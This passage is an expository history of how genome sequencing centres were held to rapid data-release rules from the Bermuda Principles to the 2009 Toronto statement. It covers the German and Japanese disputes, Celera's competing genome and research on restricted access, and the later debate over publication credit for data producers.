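Together the centers had finished 48 percent of what they promised. Washington University came closest, at 82 percent. Most centers blamed the slow work of finishing, and also mentioned shortages of staff, space and money. Some people at the meeting questioned whether the next set of predictions was any more realistic, but most centers said they were confident. The report records no penalty for missing the previous predictions.

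The comparison made the institutes report their output more honestly. The Whitehead Institute at MIT told the 1997 meeting that it had finished 2.1 Mb, but later cut that figure to 0.08 Mb because the rest was still in progress. The Department of Energy's institute reduced its 1997 total from 4 Mb to 0.96 Mb to count only sequence that met the agreed standard. In the University of Adelaide and Duke University interview, Peterson said the earlier mapping work had been much harder to supervise because nobody ever developed standards for it.

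The last two columns give a rough measure of how much of their finished sequence the centers had released, which was 93 percent. The University of Tokyo had produced 4 percent of the total but accounted for about a quarter of the undeposited sequence, probably because a Japanese government rule sent finished data through a state database first. The centers supplied these figures themselves, and they were hard to confirm from the public databases. Of three methods used to count the centers' finished sequence in GenBank, two gave about 100 Mb and the third gave 60 Mb. Two years after agreeing to immediate release, the delegates still had no list of what each center had submitted, and they agreed that one would be useful.

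### Checking the finished sequence

A center could have met its targets by lowering its standards, so the delegates also had to agree on what counted as finished. In 1997 they settled on 99.99 percent accuracy, or at most one wrong letter in 10,000. Across a genome of three billion letters, that allows about 300,000 errors. Their eventual goal was no gaps, but for the time being they would accept one per 250,000 letters, or about 12,000 in all. Venter hated the accuracy standard, but Olson was one of its strongest supporters because he wanted a reference sequence that scientists could analyze for generations.

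The centers checked one another's work by exchanging raw data. One center gave another its original readings for a piece of DNA, and the second center reassembled them and compared the result with the sequence in the public database. The 1997 delegates proposed giving the same readings to two centers, hoping they would compete to find mistakes.

Centers funded by the NHGRI had completed two of these exercises by the 1998 meeting. Most of the clones they reviewed met the standard, and the groups whose sequence fell short re-analyzed it. Some errors came from clones that had lost part of their DNA, so the checkers found it useful to have the biological materials as well as the data. The Sanger Centre also inspected its own sequence and found most of the errors in older data. When it had tried every available method and still could not read a stretch with confidence, it tagged the published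 sequence to warn users, roughly once every 100 kb.

Everyone at the 1998 meeting agreed to join an international exercise. The main part would start after October 9, the deadline for American centers' next grant applications to the NHGRI, and end in time for their review. A center with poor results would therefore be explaining them while reviewers considered its next budget. These exercises could test whether a sequence was accurate, but not whether the center had released it promptly.

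### Germany, Japan, France and China

In Germany, Japan and France, the leading sequencers were often more willing to release their data than the governments that paid them. The German program began in 1995 and was meant to help the country's drug and biotechnology companies as well as its scientists. After critics complained that industry was contributing nothing, the research ministry invited eight companies, including Bayer and BASF, to form a consortium. The companies paid for a patenting and licensing agency, but not for any sequencing, and in return got an early look at the data.

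German laboratories had to put their sequences in a restricted database in Berlin. They could keep an entry confidential for up to six months, and the companies then had three months of privileged access to negotiate licenses or collaborations. A sequence could therefore stay out of public view for nine months. The ministry thought this was in line with normal practice, which was true for most of genetics.

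Delegates at the 1997 Bermuda meeting objected to the German policy "in the strongest possible terms". They feared it would endanger early release elsewhere and that other centers would have to sequence the same regions again. André Rosenthal, one of the three leaders of the German sequencing consortium, agreed with them. He defended daily release on German television and radio, and threatened to refuse a grant of nearly DM20 million (about $12 million) unless he could put his data on the Internet immediately.

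On March 21, 1997, Collins and Patrinos warned the ministry in a letter that if it kept the restrictions, the German program was "not, in fact, participating in the Human Genome Project". The ministry informally suspended the companies' access that month. In May it held a summit in Bonn and invited all the important American and British figures, but none came. By the 1998 Bermuda meeting, the ministry had formally lifted the policy for the sequencing consortium, to applause from the delegates. Other laboratories in the German program remained under the old rules until 2004.

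The ministry later told the historians that its main aim had been to spare German scientists distress and keep them equal members of the international project. It also said it could not trace any patents directly to the delay. This is only weak evidence that the companies' early access was worthless, because the arrangement lasted such a short time.

The Americans had a domestic reason to press so hard. Branscomb recalled that some of the US political support for giving the data away depended on other countries doing the same. The Americans' only threat against Germany was to exclude its scientists from the project, because the sequence was public and they could not withhold it.

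Japan's rules mainly delayed finished sequence. The Japan Science and Technology Corporation (JST), which paid for the work, let laboratories decide when to release unfinished data but required finished data to go through its database. In 1998 a laboratory had up to three months to hand over its finished sequence, and the JST then took about three months to check it, so the public might wait six months, compared with nine a year earlier. Yoshiyuki Sakaki, the leading Japanese sequencer, was posting his unfinished sequence almost daily, but some of the other teams may have been holding theirs back.

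In March 1998 Collins, Patrinos and Morgan complained in a letter to Kenichi Matsubara, a senior figure in Japanese genome research, that only Sakaki seemed to be following the rules on unfinished sequence. They also wrote that they could not find out why the JST needed to review finished data, and that the review took an undefined time, although the reports of the last two Bermuda meetings had put it at about three months. They warned of "significant" consequences for international cooperation but did not openly threaten to exclude Japan. Some participants suspected that the Japanese authorities were looking for genes to patent, but Maxson Jones and colleagues leave the question open.

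Japan never formally adopted the Bermuda Principles. In October 1998 Sakaki took charge of a new sequencing program and released both finished and unfinished data under what he called a "non-written agreement" with his funder. Two of the other teams completed their grants under the original rules.

France avoided a confrontation by applying different release rules to different projects. Genoscope, the national sequencing center, began work in 1997 under Jean Weissenbach. He followed the Bermuda rules for its in-house projects, including human chromosomes 3 and 14, but could not promise the same for collaborations with other French laboratories. The research ministry wanted patents from its investment in biomedicine, and decisions on releasing data from these collaborations were to be made case by case. "We are not as strong as the Sanger Centre," Weissenbach said, explaining that the Sanger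 Centre could impose its rules on its collaborators.

None of Genoscope's collaborations involved human DNA in 1998, so the exception had little effect on the HGP at the time. The delegates still worried about later projects and offered to help change the policy. Weissenbach never received a warning letter, but he had seen the reaction to the German policy and feared a similar one. He had no formal policy even for in-house projects, and recalled that it was "easier to just follow the rules".

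China joined the HGP in 1999 on condition that its two funders, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the science ministry, complied with daily release. The existing members could settle this before China joined, which was much simpler than persuading a government to drop a policy it had already announced to its own industry.

### How quickly the centers released data

In 1996 most centers thought releasing data within a few days, or even a few weeks, was optimistic. The 1997 meeting kept the 24-hour deadline but raised the release threshold from 1 kb to 2 kb, which gave centers slightly longer to assemble their fragments. The 2 kb threshold lasted and still appears in *Revisiting Bermuda*, a later article in The Scientist about extending the rule to other projects.

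Some centers fell far short of this standard because of technical problems, releasing data "as infrequently as quarterly", according to the 1997 meeting report as quoted by Maxson Jones and colleagues. Quarterly release was still faster than the old six-month rule required, but about 90 times slower than daily release. The organizers marked the report confidential, and researchers later obtained it through a freedom of information request, according to its catalogue record, *1997 Bermuda meeting report & revised delegates list* (2013). HUGO's public summary said only that the delegates had reaffirmed rapid release and that scientists and funders should make sure everyone followed it. Branscomb's "public humiliation" was therefore partly hidden from the public, although outsiders could look at each center's files.

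A year later, the American agencies told the meeting that some of their centers had not yet complied fully but were taking steps to. Most of the American, British and German centers reported either meeting the target of immediate release or aspiring to it. The meeting's report does not give the number in each group. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that only a few NIH grantees could keep to a daily schedule.

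Most unfinished sequence was on the centers' own websites, even though GenBank now had a division for it. Rosenthal's group visited every site to see whether an outside biologist could use what was posted. They recommended that centers link each sequence to the corresponding map, and they considered it absolutely necessary that visitors be able to search for similar sequences. A center could satisfy the rule by posting its contigs every night, even if it provided neither the links nor the search.

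The 1998 delegates extended immediate release to mouse sequence and urged every publicly funded large-scale sequencing project to adopt it, whatever the organism. Mark Guyer published their appeal in *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence* (1998), noting that they had agreed to it as individual scientists and that it did not bind any funding agency. Sakaki seems to have agreed with the mouse proposal, but he said that accepting it was beyond his responsibility. Later that year, the HGP applied the principles to all its model organisms.

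The project's 2001 paper on the draft genome described the data as "updated daily throughout the project". This fairly describes the Sanger Centre after May 1996, but the project's own meeting reports contradict it for several other centers.

### Which methods worked?

The American agencies had already set a six-month deadline for release, but the NIH could hardly police it, so grant conditions alone do not explain why release improved. Under the Bermuda rule, outsiders could see the contigs, and centers had to report their output against an agreed standard. The funders could therefore recognize a slow center, and two of them controlled nearly all the money it would need next. The 1996 condition threatened no particular punishment, so it probably mattered more that the centers expected to apply for further grants. Maxson Jones and colleagues describe no case in which a funder withdrew a grant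 over late release.

The threat of exclusion was the main means of enforcement abroad, particularly in Germany, where the ministry itself cited membership as its reason for changing its policy. But local scientists also helped. Rosenthal was ready to give up his own grant, and Sakaki and Weissenbach were already releasing what they could. If the German sequencers had liked their government's policy, Collins and Patrinos would have had to choose between tolerating it and losing a partner.

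The evidence that the claims cap worked is weaker, because it was in place for only about a year before centers began treating claims as expressions of interest. Centers still promised too much when they had to make annual promises, though some were forced to correct their totals. The evidence for exchanging raw data is better, because centers found errors this way and re-examined their sequence.

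Contreras (2010), in *Bermuda's Legacy*, calls the principles a significant achievement of "private ordering", in which the people in a field make its rules without waiting for legislation. This describes the meeting in Bermuda well but fits the enforcement less well, because a US government agency made release a condition of public money, and officials from two US agencies wrote to a foreign ministry to get its policy changed. Patrinos, who signed both warning letters, later said that the principles had sounded "like a declaration of war" on people whose governments had different ideas.

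This pressure could do little for a center that wanted to release its data but lacked the equipment or staff. Olson remembered the rule as suited to an ideal world where data flowed smoothly, while in his laboratory "we had technicians getting sick" and computers broke down. The centers that released data quarterly in 1997 blamed technical problems, and better software or another technician would probably have helped them more than a warning letter.

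## The contest with Celera and the evidence on open release

The HGP's funders could press a slow center because it depended on their grants. In May 1998 Craig Venter announced a rival effort that didn't depend on them. He and Perkin-Elmer, a manufacturer of sequencing machines, planned to form a company to sequence most of the human genome in three years for $300 million, according to the DOE Human Genome Project newsletter article *Private-Sector Sequencing Planned* (1998). By then the US government had spent about $1.9 billion on the public project, which its leaders expected to finish in 2005.

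The company, which became Celera Genomics, planned to release new sequence data every three months and to patent 100 to 300 "gene systems". In *Statement of J. Craig Venter, PhD, President, Celera Genomics*, Venter (2001) described the original aim as sequencing the genome and building an information business on it.

Celera expected to be fast because it would skip the public centers' step of mapping clones before sequencing them. It would break up the whole genome at once, sequence the fragments, and use software to put them in order, a method called whole-genome shotgun sequencing. The method's weakness is that software can easily join two fragments that look alike but come from different places, because human DNA contains many repeated stretches. Venter's institute had used the method on microbes, which have few repeats.

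### The hearing of June 1998

Less than six weeks after the announcement, a House subcommittee held a hearing on what it meant for the public project. Tim Roemer, the senior Democrat, asked whether Congress should scale back the federal program because of the company's promise (official record, House Committee on Science, *The Human Genome Project*, 1998). He suspected this would be premature, and he also worried about private control of genetic information.

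Collins responded in his written testimony, *The Human Genome Project* (1998), that the private plan differed from the public one in quality and access. He expected Celera's sequence to contain tens of thousands of gaps, which the company did not intend to fill completely. Celera planned to release data quarterly, while the HGP released it daily, and Collins warned that "any delay can result in wasted effort in research". His advisers thought quarterly release was commendable for a company but feared Celera might release less if business pressures grew.

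Collins also told Congress that every sequencer funded by the NIH and the Department of Energy had agreed to submit new data within 24 hours. Some of them were not yet complying fully, so the contrast between daily and quarterly release was partly a comparison of what each side had promised.

Patrinos, testifying for the Department of Energy at the same hearing, was more welcoming and said he understood that the company would share its data promptly. Both officials wanted the public project to continue, and Collins denied that the two efforts were in a race. Smaglik reported in *Private Genome Sequencing Effort May Hasten Separate Public Venture* that everyone spoke of cooperation while the projects were proceeding separately.

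The public project kept its funding. The testimony cannot show how much daily release contributed, because Collins relied at least as heavily on the argument about quality. The Wellcome Trust had already doubled its commitment in May, according to a *New York Times* headline in the hearing record. The project's leaders then moved the completion date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to produce a rough draft first. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, notes that many observers attributed the faster schedule to Celera.

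Five centers did most of the work on the draft: the Sanger Centre, Washington University, the Whitehead Institute, Baylor College of Medicine and the Department of Energy's institute. They had already produced about three-quarters of the human sequence that the project finished in the year to February 1998. Concentrating the work in so few centers made a daily rule more practical, because the project now relied less on the small laboratories that would have struggled to post data nightly.

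### What each side could take from the other

Celera could download the public project's sequence every night, free and without conditions, but the public project did not have the same access to Celera's.

Celera began sequencing in 1999 and disclosed a draft genome in February 2001. A few companies that subscribed early received updates before then, but Williams understands that Celera first released the vast majority of its data with the draft. If so, Celera did not keep its commitment to release its human sequence quarterly, and Collins's advisers had been right to doubt that it would.

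Anyone could view Celera's draft on its website or order a free DVD, but only after agreeing not to redistribute the data or use it commercially. Academic scientists could use it for noncommercial research and publish their results. A company that wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a license. Among larger institutions, drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities and nonprofit organizations paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. Because of the ban on redistribution, the public project could not simply copy Celera's sequence into GenBank.

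The HGP's leaders could have reduced this imbalance by attaching conditions to their data, such as requiring anyone who combined it with new sequence to release the result. They chose instead to put the data in the public domain, so Celera broke no rule by using it.

Public release limited what Celera could sell, because the company had exclusive control only over sequence that the public project had not yet released. Williams counts 1,682 genes under Celera's exclusive control in 2001, about 6 percent of the 27,882 genes in her data. Everyone knew that the public project would reach those genes by 2003. Venter said that drug companies subscribed anyway because "They didn't want to wait for it."

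### How independent was Celera's genome?

Celera published its draft in *Science* in the same month that the HGP published its own in *Nature*. *The sequence of the human genome* (Venter et al., 2001) reports that Celera combined its own data with the HGP's. Celera had made 27 million readings of DNA from five people, enough to cover each letter about five times on average. It also cut the public sequence into 550-letter pieces and fed them into its assembly software.

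Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2002), who led three public centers, objected in *On the sequencing of the human genome* to calling the result an independent genome, because Celera had published no assembly made only from its own data. They were particularly concerned about how Celera had cut up the public sequence. Real sequencing produces fragments at random, which leaves gaps and overlaps too short for software to recognize. Celera's pieces were evenly spaced, each overlapping the next by half its length, so software could easily put them back in order.

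They tested this on the finished sequence of human chromosome 22. When they cut it into evenly spaced pieces that covered each letter twice, their software rebuilt it with half the sequence in contigs of at least 421 kb. With random pieces that covered each letter five times, that length was only 11 kb. They concluded that Celera's procedure had implicitly preserved the public project's assembly.

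Celera had also made a second assembly, which sorted its readings into regions using the public project's clones and maps before joining them. Waterston and his coauthors considered this a revised version of the public genome, and noted that all the biological analysis in Celera's paper relied on this second assembly. They argued that Celera had not yet shown that whole-genome shotgun sequencing worked on a large mammal, but did not claim that it could not work.

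The Celera team replied the next month in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. Myers, Sutton and colleagues said they had started from 677,708 separate public contigs, not from the HGP's assembled genome. They argued that Celera's own paired reads had put the contigs in order. Celera had read both ends of DNA fragments whose approximate length it knew. If the two ends matched different contigs, those contigs had to lie near each other, and the software could estimate the distance between them.

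They also repeated the chromosome 22 test under more realistic conditions. Only about 20 percent of the public data they used was finished sequence, and the rest contained errors, so their software had to accept imperfect overlaps. It also had to handle repeats from the whole genome, of which chromosome 22 is about 1 percent. Under these conditions, half of the rebuilt sequence for the chromosome lay in contigs of at least 20.4 kb. When they did the same with all the public data, the figure was 6.8 kb, and the software produced about 2.1 million contigs from the original 677,708.

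This is a good answer to the claim that the public assembly had passed through Celera's software intact, but it does not make Celera's genome independent. Myers and colleagues conceded that neither of their assemblies was a completely "pure" application of the whole-genome method, since both used the public sequence for extra coverage and the second also used the public maps. Waterston and his coauthors were probably right that nobody could tell from the 2001 paper how much each dataset had contributed.

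The argument continued for two more years. Adams, Sutton and colleagues (2003), in *The independence of our genome assemblies*, rejected the description of their genome as a refinement of the public one. Istrail and colleagues (2004), in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, reported an assembly that Celera had made in 2001 from its own readings, supplemented by short readings from the ends of large clones. Venter told Holding (2004), in *Celera defends human sequence*, that he hoped this would end "all this whining" about the public data. The assembly reported in 2004 is much better evidence that the whole-genome shotgun method worked on human DNA, but the genome Celera published in 2001 still depended partly on public sequence.

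The Bermuda delegates had wanted companies to use the public sequence, so Celera's use of it was not a failure of the release rule. The quarrel between the two sides, which both had reputations at stake, can make it sound like one. Combining the public data with Celera's produced a genome with better long-range order than the public draft, but the delegates had not arranged for the public to receive the combined version on equally open terms.

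### Did restricted access slow later research?

Celera's restrictions also let researchers measure some effects of openness. The company's contract terms covered some genes while similar genes were already public, and the restrictions ended when the public project sequenced the covered genes in 2002 or 2003. Williams, an economist at MIT, used this difference in a study first circulated in 2010 and published in 2013.

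She compared the 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 others sequenced in 2001. For each gene she counted papers on its connection with diseases and other traits, and recorded whether scientists had found such a connection and whether a laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it. The first two columns give her averages. The last column gives the adjusted gap between the groups as a percentage of the average for all genes, using her two estimates that allow for earlier research on each gene.

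| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes | Adjusted shortfall for Celera genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 12–15% |
| Any reported link to a trait | 40.1% | 56.3% | 28–35% |
| A well-established link to a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% | 17–21% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 22–23% |

The adjustment matters because the genes left to Celera tended to be less interesting, since some public laboratories had targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one for Huntington's disease. Scientists had published less about Celera's genes even before 2001. Adjusting for this cuts the gap in papers by more than half, to below Williams's overall estimate of 20 to 30 percent.

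She therefore used timing in two further tests. In one, she followed each gene from 2001 to 2009 and measured how the number of papers about it changed when it became public. Comparing each gene with itself removed any lasting differences between genes, and she also allowed for changes that affected all genes in a given year. A gene had about 0.11 fewer papers a year while Celera's restrictions applied, and the average for all genes was 0.24. Publication rose in the first year after the restrictions ended and stayed higher.

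In the other test, she compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes would become public first, so the order was close to accidental for her purposes. Annual publications on the two groups soon converged, but through 2009 the genes released in 2003 remained less likely to have a known link to a trait. Her results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research for each extra year of restriction, although the difference between the groups was statistically significant in only some years.

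The restrictions affected academic research even though Celera allowed it. Williams suggests this was because scientists were unsure what the contract permitted. One scientist told Williams she did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Companies had different problems. They usually negotiated a license only after investing in a product, when Celera could demand more, and they had to reveal their idea to a company that might develop it first.

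Williams also reports that Murray and colleagues found similar results in a study of genetically engineered mice. After DuPont's restrictions on certain mice ended, citations to papers on those mice rose by 20 to 40 percent relative to papers on unaffected mice. This makes it less likely that her findings are specific to Celera.

The gap between the two groups may overstate the total loss of research, because scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have studied other genes instead. Williams also takes Celera's entry into the contest as given. If the prospect of selling the data sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, the public may have gained more from that than it lost through a year or two of restrictions on 6 percent of the genes. She concludes that it would have been better to reward Celera another way, for instance by paying it a lump sum to release its data.

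### Were patents as harmful as restricted data?

The Bermuda delegates also wanted to keep patents off raw sequence, but the evidence for that part of their case is weaker. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) linked the gene sequences claimed in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later scientific research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable than others even before they were patented, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Using two methods to account for this, they found that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later innovation.

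Both results can be right. Celera made people accept a contract before they could see the sequence, whereas a patent application eventually puts the sequence in a public document. A scientist could work on a patented gene without first signing anything, and might have had little reason to expect a lawsuit. That would explain why patents did less harm, though Sampat and Williams's average does not rule out serious harm from particular patents. It also does not show what would have happened if the sequencing centers had patented large blocks of the genome, which the HGP's funders were trying to prevent.

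The results suggest that a data-release rule should give terms of access at least as much attention as ownership. Anyone could view Celera's draft from February 2001, and academics could use it for free, yet the genes it covered still received less research. A laboratory that posts its data promptly under confusing or restrictive terms may lose some of the benefit of posting it.

### Is one day better than a few weeks?

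Williams's study supports open access, but it cannot show that daily release was better than weekly or monthly release. Her data give only the year each gene became public, and the restrictions she studied lasted up to two years. She also compares genes under different conditions of use, whereas the Bermuda argument over timing was about data that would be equally free to use whenever it was released.

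Her finding about a lost year allows a rough calculation. If research falls behind by as long as the data is unavailable, a center that waits three weeks instead of one day sets back work on that sequence by about three weeks. This could matter to a biologist close to finding a disease gene. For most genes, the loss would be smaller because nobody would have been ready to use the sequence that week. The calculation also assumes that her finding for a year holds for a few days, which yearly data can't show.

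Drug companies paid millions of dollars a year in subscriptions for sequence data they could have had free within two years, which is evidence that some users valued early access. But this again shows the value of avoiding a wait of months or years, and only for large companies that were themselves racing to develop drugs.

Collins gave Congress no figures when he said that any delay could waste effort. Biologists' memories of checking the new entries every night or morning are better evidence that people wanted daily data, but the biologists did not measure what they would have lost with weekly updates. A better test would compare the HGP's centers in 1997, when some posted nightly and others as rarely as every three months, to see whether outside scientists found genes sooner in the regions released faster. The comparison would have to account for the faster centers also being larger and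 better equipped.

Daily release made little difference to the contest with Celera. For its 2001 genome, Celera used the public data available in September 2000, so monthly posting would have given it almost the same material and taken nearly as many genes out of its exclusive control. But daily release gave Collins a simple contrast to present to Congress, and it kept the centers from reading their own data long before everyone else. Both are reasons to prefer daily to monthly release, even if the science would have moved at the same speed.

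## Credit for data producers and the Fort Lauderdale agreement, 1998 to 2009

Daily release also let outsiders publish the first analysis of a sequencing center's data. A center might spend years sequencing an organism's DNA, closing the gaps and marking the genes. The Bermuda Principles did not prevent a biologist elsewhere from downloading the contigs and writing about them before the center had finished.

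Biologists had little experience with large amounts of public data that nobody had written up. Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist whose work Maxson Jones and colleagues discuss, calls it "UJAD" data, for "unpublished in journals and available in databases". In 2000 *Nature* announced that it did not count a database entry as prior publication, even if the entry proposed functions for the genes. This helped producers, who could post their sequence and still offer the journal a paper about it, but it also confirmed that posting sequence did not count as publishing. Between 1998 and 2003, the HGP's leaders revised their policy several times to clarify what users could publish.

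### The producers' complaint

In September 2000, Rowen, Wong and colleagues made the data producers' case in *Science* with *Publication rights in the era of open data release policies*. Two of them, Lee Rowen and Leroy Hood, had directed the sequencing of a region of mouse DNA that contains many immune system genes, and had posted about 1.5 Mb of it with the genes marked. *Immunology Today* then published two reviews based on those genes before Rowen and Hood had published their own paper. They objected that reviews should come after the primary paper.

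In a note under a table of the genes, the reviewers credited "Dr. Lee Rowen and her colleagues" with producing and annotating most of the sequence. Rowen and Hood complained that such a note did little for anyone's career, which depended on peer-reviewed papers.

A similar dispute had broken out over genome data from the parasites that cause malaria and sleeping sickness. One malaria sequencing center had posted a notice saying it expected others to get its permission before publishing analyses of whole chromosomes or the whole genome. Such notices relied on etiquette, which often worked. An outsider would write to the producers, and they would agree to share authorship or to publish two papers together. Rowen and her colleagues thought etiquette was becoming less effective because people who found sequence data on the web had no contact with its producers.

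Rowen and her colleagues took their alternative from astronomy. Scientists who help build instruments for the Hubble Space Telescope get guaranteed observing time. They announce their targets in advance, other astronomers may not propose the same observations, and the builders then have exclusive use of their data for a period. Sequencers could not have exclusive use of their data because it was already public, so Rowen and her colleagues proposed to control publication instead.

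Under their scheme, a producer could tag a database entry to show that some analyses needed permission. The entry would include the title and a short abstract of each planned paper. An outsider who wanted to publish such an analysis would negotiate with the producer and send the journal a signed release. Editors and reviewers would settle disputes, and the restrictions would end once the producer's paper appeared.

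An analysis would need permission only if it drew directly on sequence from a small number of producers and addressed a question they could reasonably have planned to study. The first condition exempted comparisons across many species, since nobody could get permission from every producer. The second exempted findings nobody could have planned, such as the discovery that bacteria often acquire genes from other species. Producers could reserve "obvious" papers, such as a description of all the genes in an organism.

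They expected the public data to support thousands of papers and asked to reserve only a few for the producers. Those few included the first description of a genome, which is likely to be one of the most cited papers about it, and the scheme set no deadline for writing it. If the producers took too long, editors would have to decide what counted as a reasonable time. Long delays were likely, since the HGP's centers had finished less than half of the sequence they promised for the year to February 1998. A slow center could have kept everyone else from publishing a basic account of sequence that had been public for years.

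### What users needed

Richard Hyman, who worked on the malaria genome, replied in a letter to *Science* in 2001. In *The Ethical Use of Unpublished DNA Sequences*, an opinion piece for The Scientist, he also asked why sequence should be available early when other experimental data normally becomes public only with a reviewed paper. He answered that even raw sequence contains useful information. He estimated that hundreds of scientists per genome project used unpublished sequence to design their own experiments or interpret their results. His own project had hoped to speed up the search for malaria drugs.

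Most of these uses would not compete with the producers' main paper. A chemist who finds a drug target in the malaria genome publishes a paper about the target. Early release could therefore keep much of its value even if outsiders had to wait to publish genome-wide analyses. The wait would mainly burden computational biologists, whose work consists of such analyses.

Roos (2001), in *Bioinformatics*, thought scientists had to be able to pick out individual genes for further study, perhaps without asking, because early release would otherwise have no purpose. But he compared publishing someone else's raw, unpublished sequence to plagiarizing a conference talk. For cases in between, he wanted reviewers to consider what the outsider had contributed and whether the producers would eventually have done the same work.

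Roos and Rowen's group therefore agreed on most of the easy cases and on one of the tests for hard ones, but differed over who should apply it. Rowen's group wanted outsiders to get the producers' permission first, whereas Roos would have left more to the ordinary judgment of reviewers. His experience with malaria genomics suggested that most disputes came from misunderstanding. Biologists did not realize how long it took to get from the first fragments to a finished genome, and sequencers underestimated the intellectual work in an outsider's analysis. Roos also hoped that universities would accept web release as a form of publication when hiring and promoting scientists, which would have dealt with Rowen's complaint more directly than reserving a paper for the producers.

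### The first publication restriction

The NIH's genome institute had already begun to restrict publication. According to NHGRI (2003), the institute's April 1997 policy required large-scale sequencing grantees to release assemblies of 2 kb or more within 24 hours. This worked for laboratories that sequenced one clone at a time, but whole-genome shotgun projects often assembled nothing until late. A center could therefore have sequenced fragments for months without having to release them.

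In December 2000 the institute therefore told centers to deposit their raw traces every week. A trace is the sequencing machine's record of a single reading, which a center produces long before any assembly. Because this gave others even more time to publish before the producers, the institute agreed to attach a condition with no expiry date. Anyone could use the traces for any purpose except to publish a complete genome assembly, or another large-scale analysis, before the producers' first paper.

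Few people paid attention to the question of credit for data producers until early 2002, when scientists began arguing about whether producers could limit the use of whole-genome assemblies in GenBank and its partner databases. One sequencer protested that others had scooped him with his own data. The Wellcome Trust called a meeting to try to resolve the argument.

### The agreement at Fort Lauderdale

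About 40 sequencers, computational biologists, journal editors, database staff and others met in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, on January 14 and 15, 2003. The meeting report, the Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), describes broad agreement, although some attendees could not make commitments for their agencies.

The participants wanted early release to apply beyond DNA sequencing, so they defined the kind of project it should cover. They called this a community resource project, meaning one devised and carried out to create data or materials "whose primary utility will be as a resource for the broad scientific community". Their examples included the human and mouse sequencing consortia and the International HapMap Project, which was cataloguing common genetic differences between people.

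The definition depends on the project's purpose, so a funder can apply it before any data exist. It excludes a laboratory that studies one disease and happens to produce data many others want. The participants treated early release as voluntary in such cases and called for incentives to encourage it. The Scientist reported that the policy might still extend to microbial sequence from a single small laboratory, which would have had fewer people to write its paper quickly. The participants also set aside clones, cell lines and other finite materials, because laboratories cannot share these the way they share files.

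They gave each of the three groups its own duties, in a system they called "tripartite responsibility".

| Group | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Funders | Designate community resource projects. Make free, unrestricted release a condition of funding and see that it happens. Pay for curation, distribution and the producers' own first analyses. Support central databases. |
| Producers | Publish a description of the project at the start, when feasible. Maintain high quality. Release data immediately and without restriction. Accept that some users will violate scientific etiquette. |
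| Users | Cite the data and acknowledge its producers. Respect the producers' interest in publishing prominent papers on it. Help journals and funders to apply these standards fairly through peer review. |

Users had much weaker duties under the agreement than under the permission system Rowen's group had wanted. They were to respect the producers' publication plans, for instance by discussing an overlapping paper with them, but remained free to use the data "in any creative way". The participants concluded that they could not guarantee producers the first paper without restrictions that would defeat the purpose of early release. They called occasional bad behavior by users a "necessary risk".

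NHGRI took the same position when it proposed an updated policy the following month. The proposal called for data to be available to everyone without restriction and omitted the exception of December 2000. Producers therefore had less formal protection after Fort Lauderdale than before. In return, the meeting's participants offered them a citable project description and asked funders to pay for their initial analyses. The funding may have been more useful than the project description, because a center that can afford to analyze its data promptly is less likely to be scooped.

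### Which release times came from where

The Fort Lauderdale participants reaffirmed the Bermuda Principles, which they summarized as rapid release of assemblies of 2 kb or more, and extended them to raw traces and whole-genome assemblies. They defined "rapid" as "as soon as possible". Their report does not give a deadline in hours or days, although Fort Lauderdale is sometimes remembered as another agreement on daily release. NHGRI's policy of February 2003 contains the specific deadlines.

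| Type of data | Fort Lauderdale report, January 2003 | NHGRI policy, February 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Assemblies of 2 kb or more from cloned DNA | As soon as possible, subject to quality standards | Within 24 hours of generation |
| Raw traces | As soon as possible, subject to quality standards | Within one week of production |
| Whole-genome shotgun assemblies | As soon as possible, subject to quality standards | As soon as possible after passing a quality evaluation |
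| Other community resources, such as protein structures | Each field to devise suitable rules | Each project to devise suitable rules |

Both of NHGRI's numerical deadlines were already in place, the 24-hour rule since 1997 and the weekly rule since 2000. The provision for whole-genome assemblies gave producers more time by letting a center check an assembly against agreed criteria before releasing it. Maynard Olson had wanted something close to this for sequence data in 1996. While the center checked the assembly, users could see the traces, which were already public.

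### Toronto and the marker paper

In May 2009 Genome Canada and other funders held a workshop in Toronto to extend early release to more kinds of data. NHGRI's *Prepublication Data Sharing* (2009) lists chemical structures and metabolic data among them. The organizers also had to publicize the existing rules, because many scientists outside the big sequencing centers did not know the details.

The Toronto participants advised funders to require early release when a dataset was large, broadly useful, likely to serve as a reference, and supported by the scientists who would use it. For a project testing a particular hypothesis, they recommended requiring release only when the paper came out. They wanted funders to announce the requirement in the call for applications, so that nobody would learn of it only after winning a grant.

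NHGRI's summary describes the earlier guidelines as reserving the right of sequencing centers to be first to describe and analyze their complete data. The Fort Lauderdale participants had declined to guarantee this and treated it as an expectation of good manners. Within six years, the institute was describing that expectation as a right.

The Toronto participants limited this right. Producers could ask for a protected period, but it should cover only global analyses of the data and ideally end within a year. Neither Rowen's scheme nor the 2000 restriction had such a deadline. Producers were to state their plans in a citable document, usually a marker paper, which is a short publication describing a dataset in progress and the analyses its producers intend to publish. The Fort Lauderdale participants had proposed the same thing, called a "Project Description".

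For example, the Swine Genome Sequencing Consortium presented its publication plans at a conference at the Sanger Institute in November 2009. On July 19, 2010, it published them as a marker paper, *Pig genome sequence*, which cites the Toronto statement. A biologist studying one pig gene could then use the data, cite the consortium and publish at any time. A biologist planning a survey of the whole genome could check the marker paper for overlap with the consortium's plans. If there was any, the Toronto rules called for the two sides to discuss timing, and they might publish their papers at the same time. Reviewers were to check the conditions on any data that a paper's authors had not produced.

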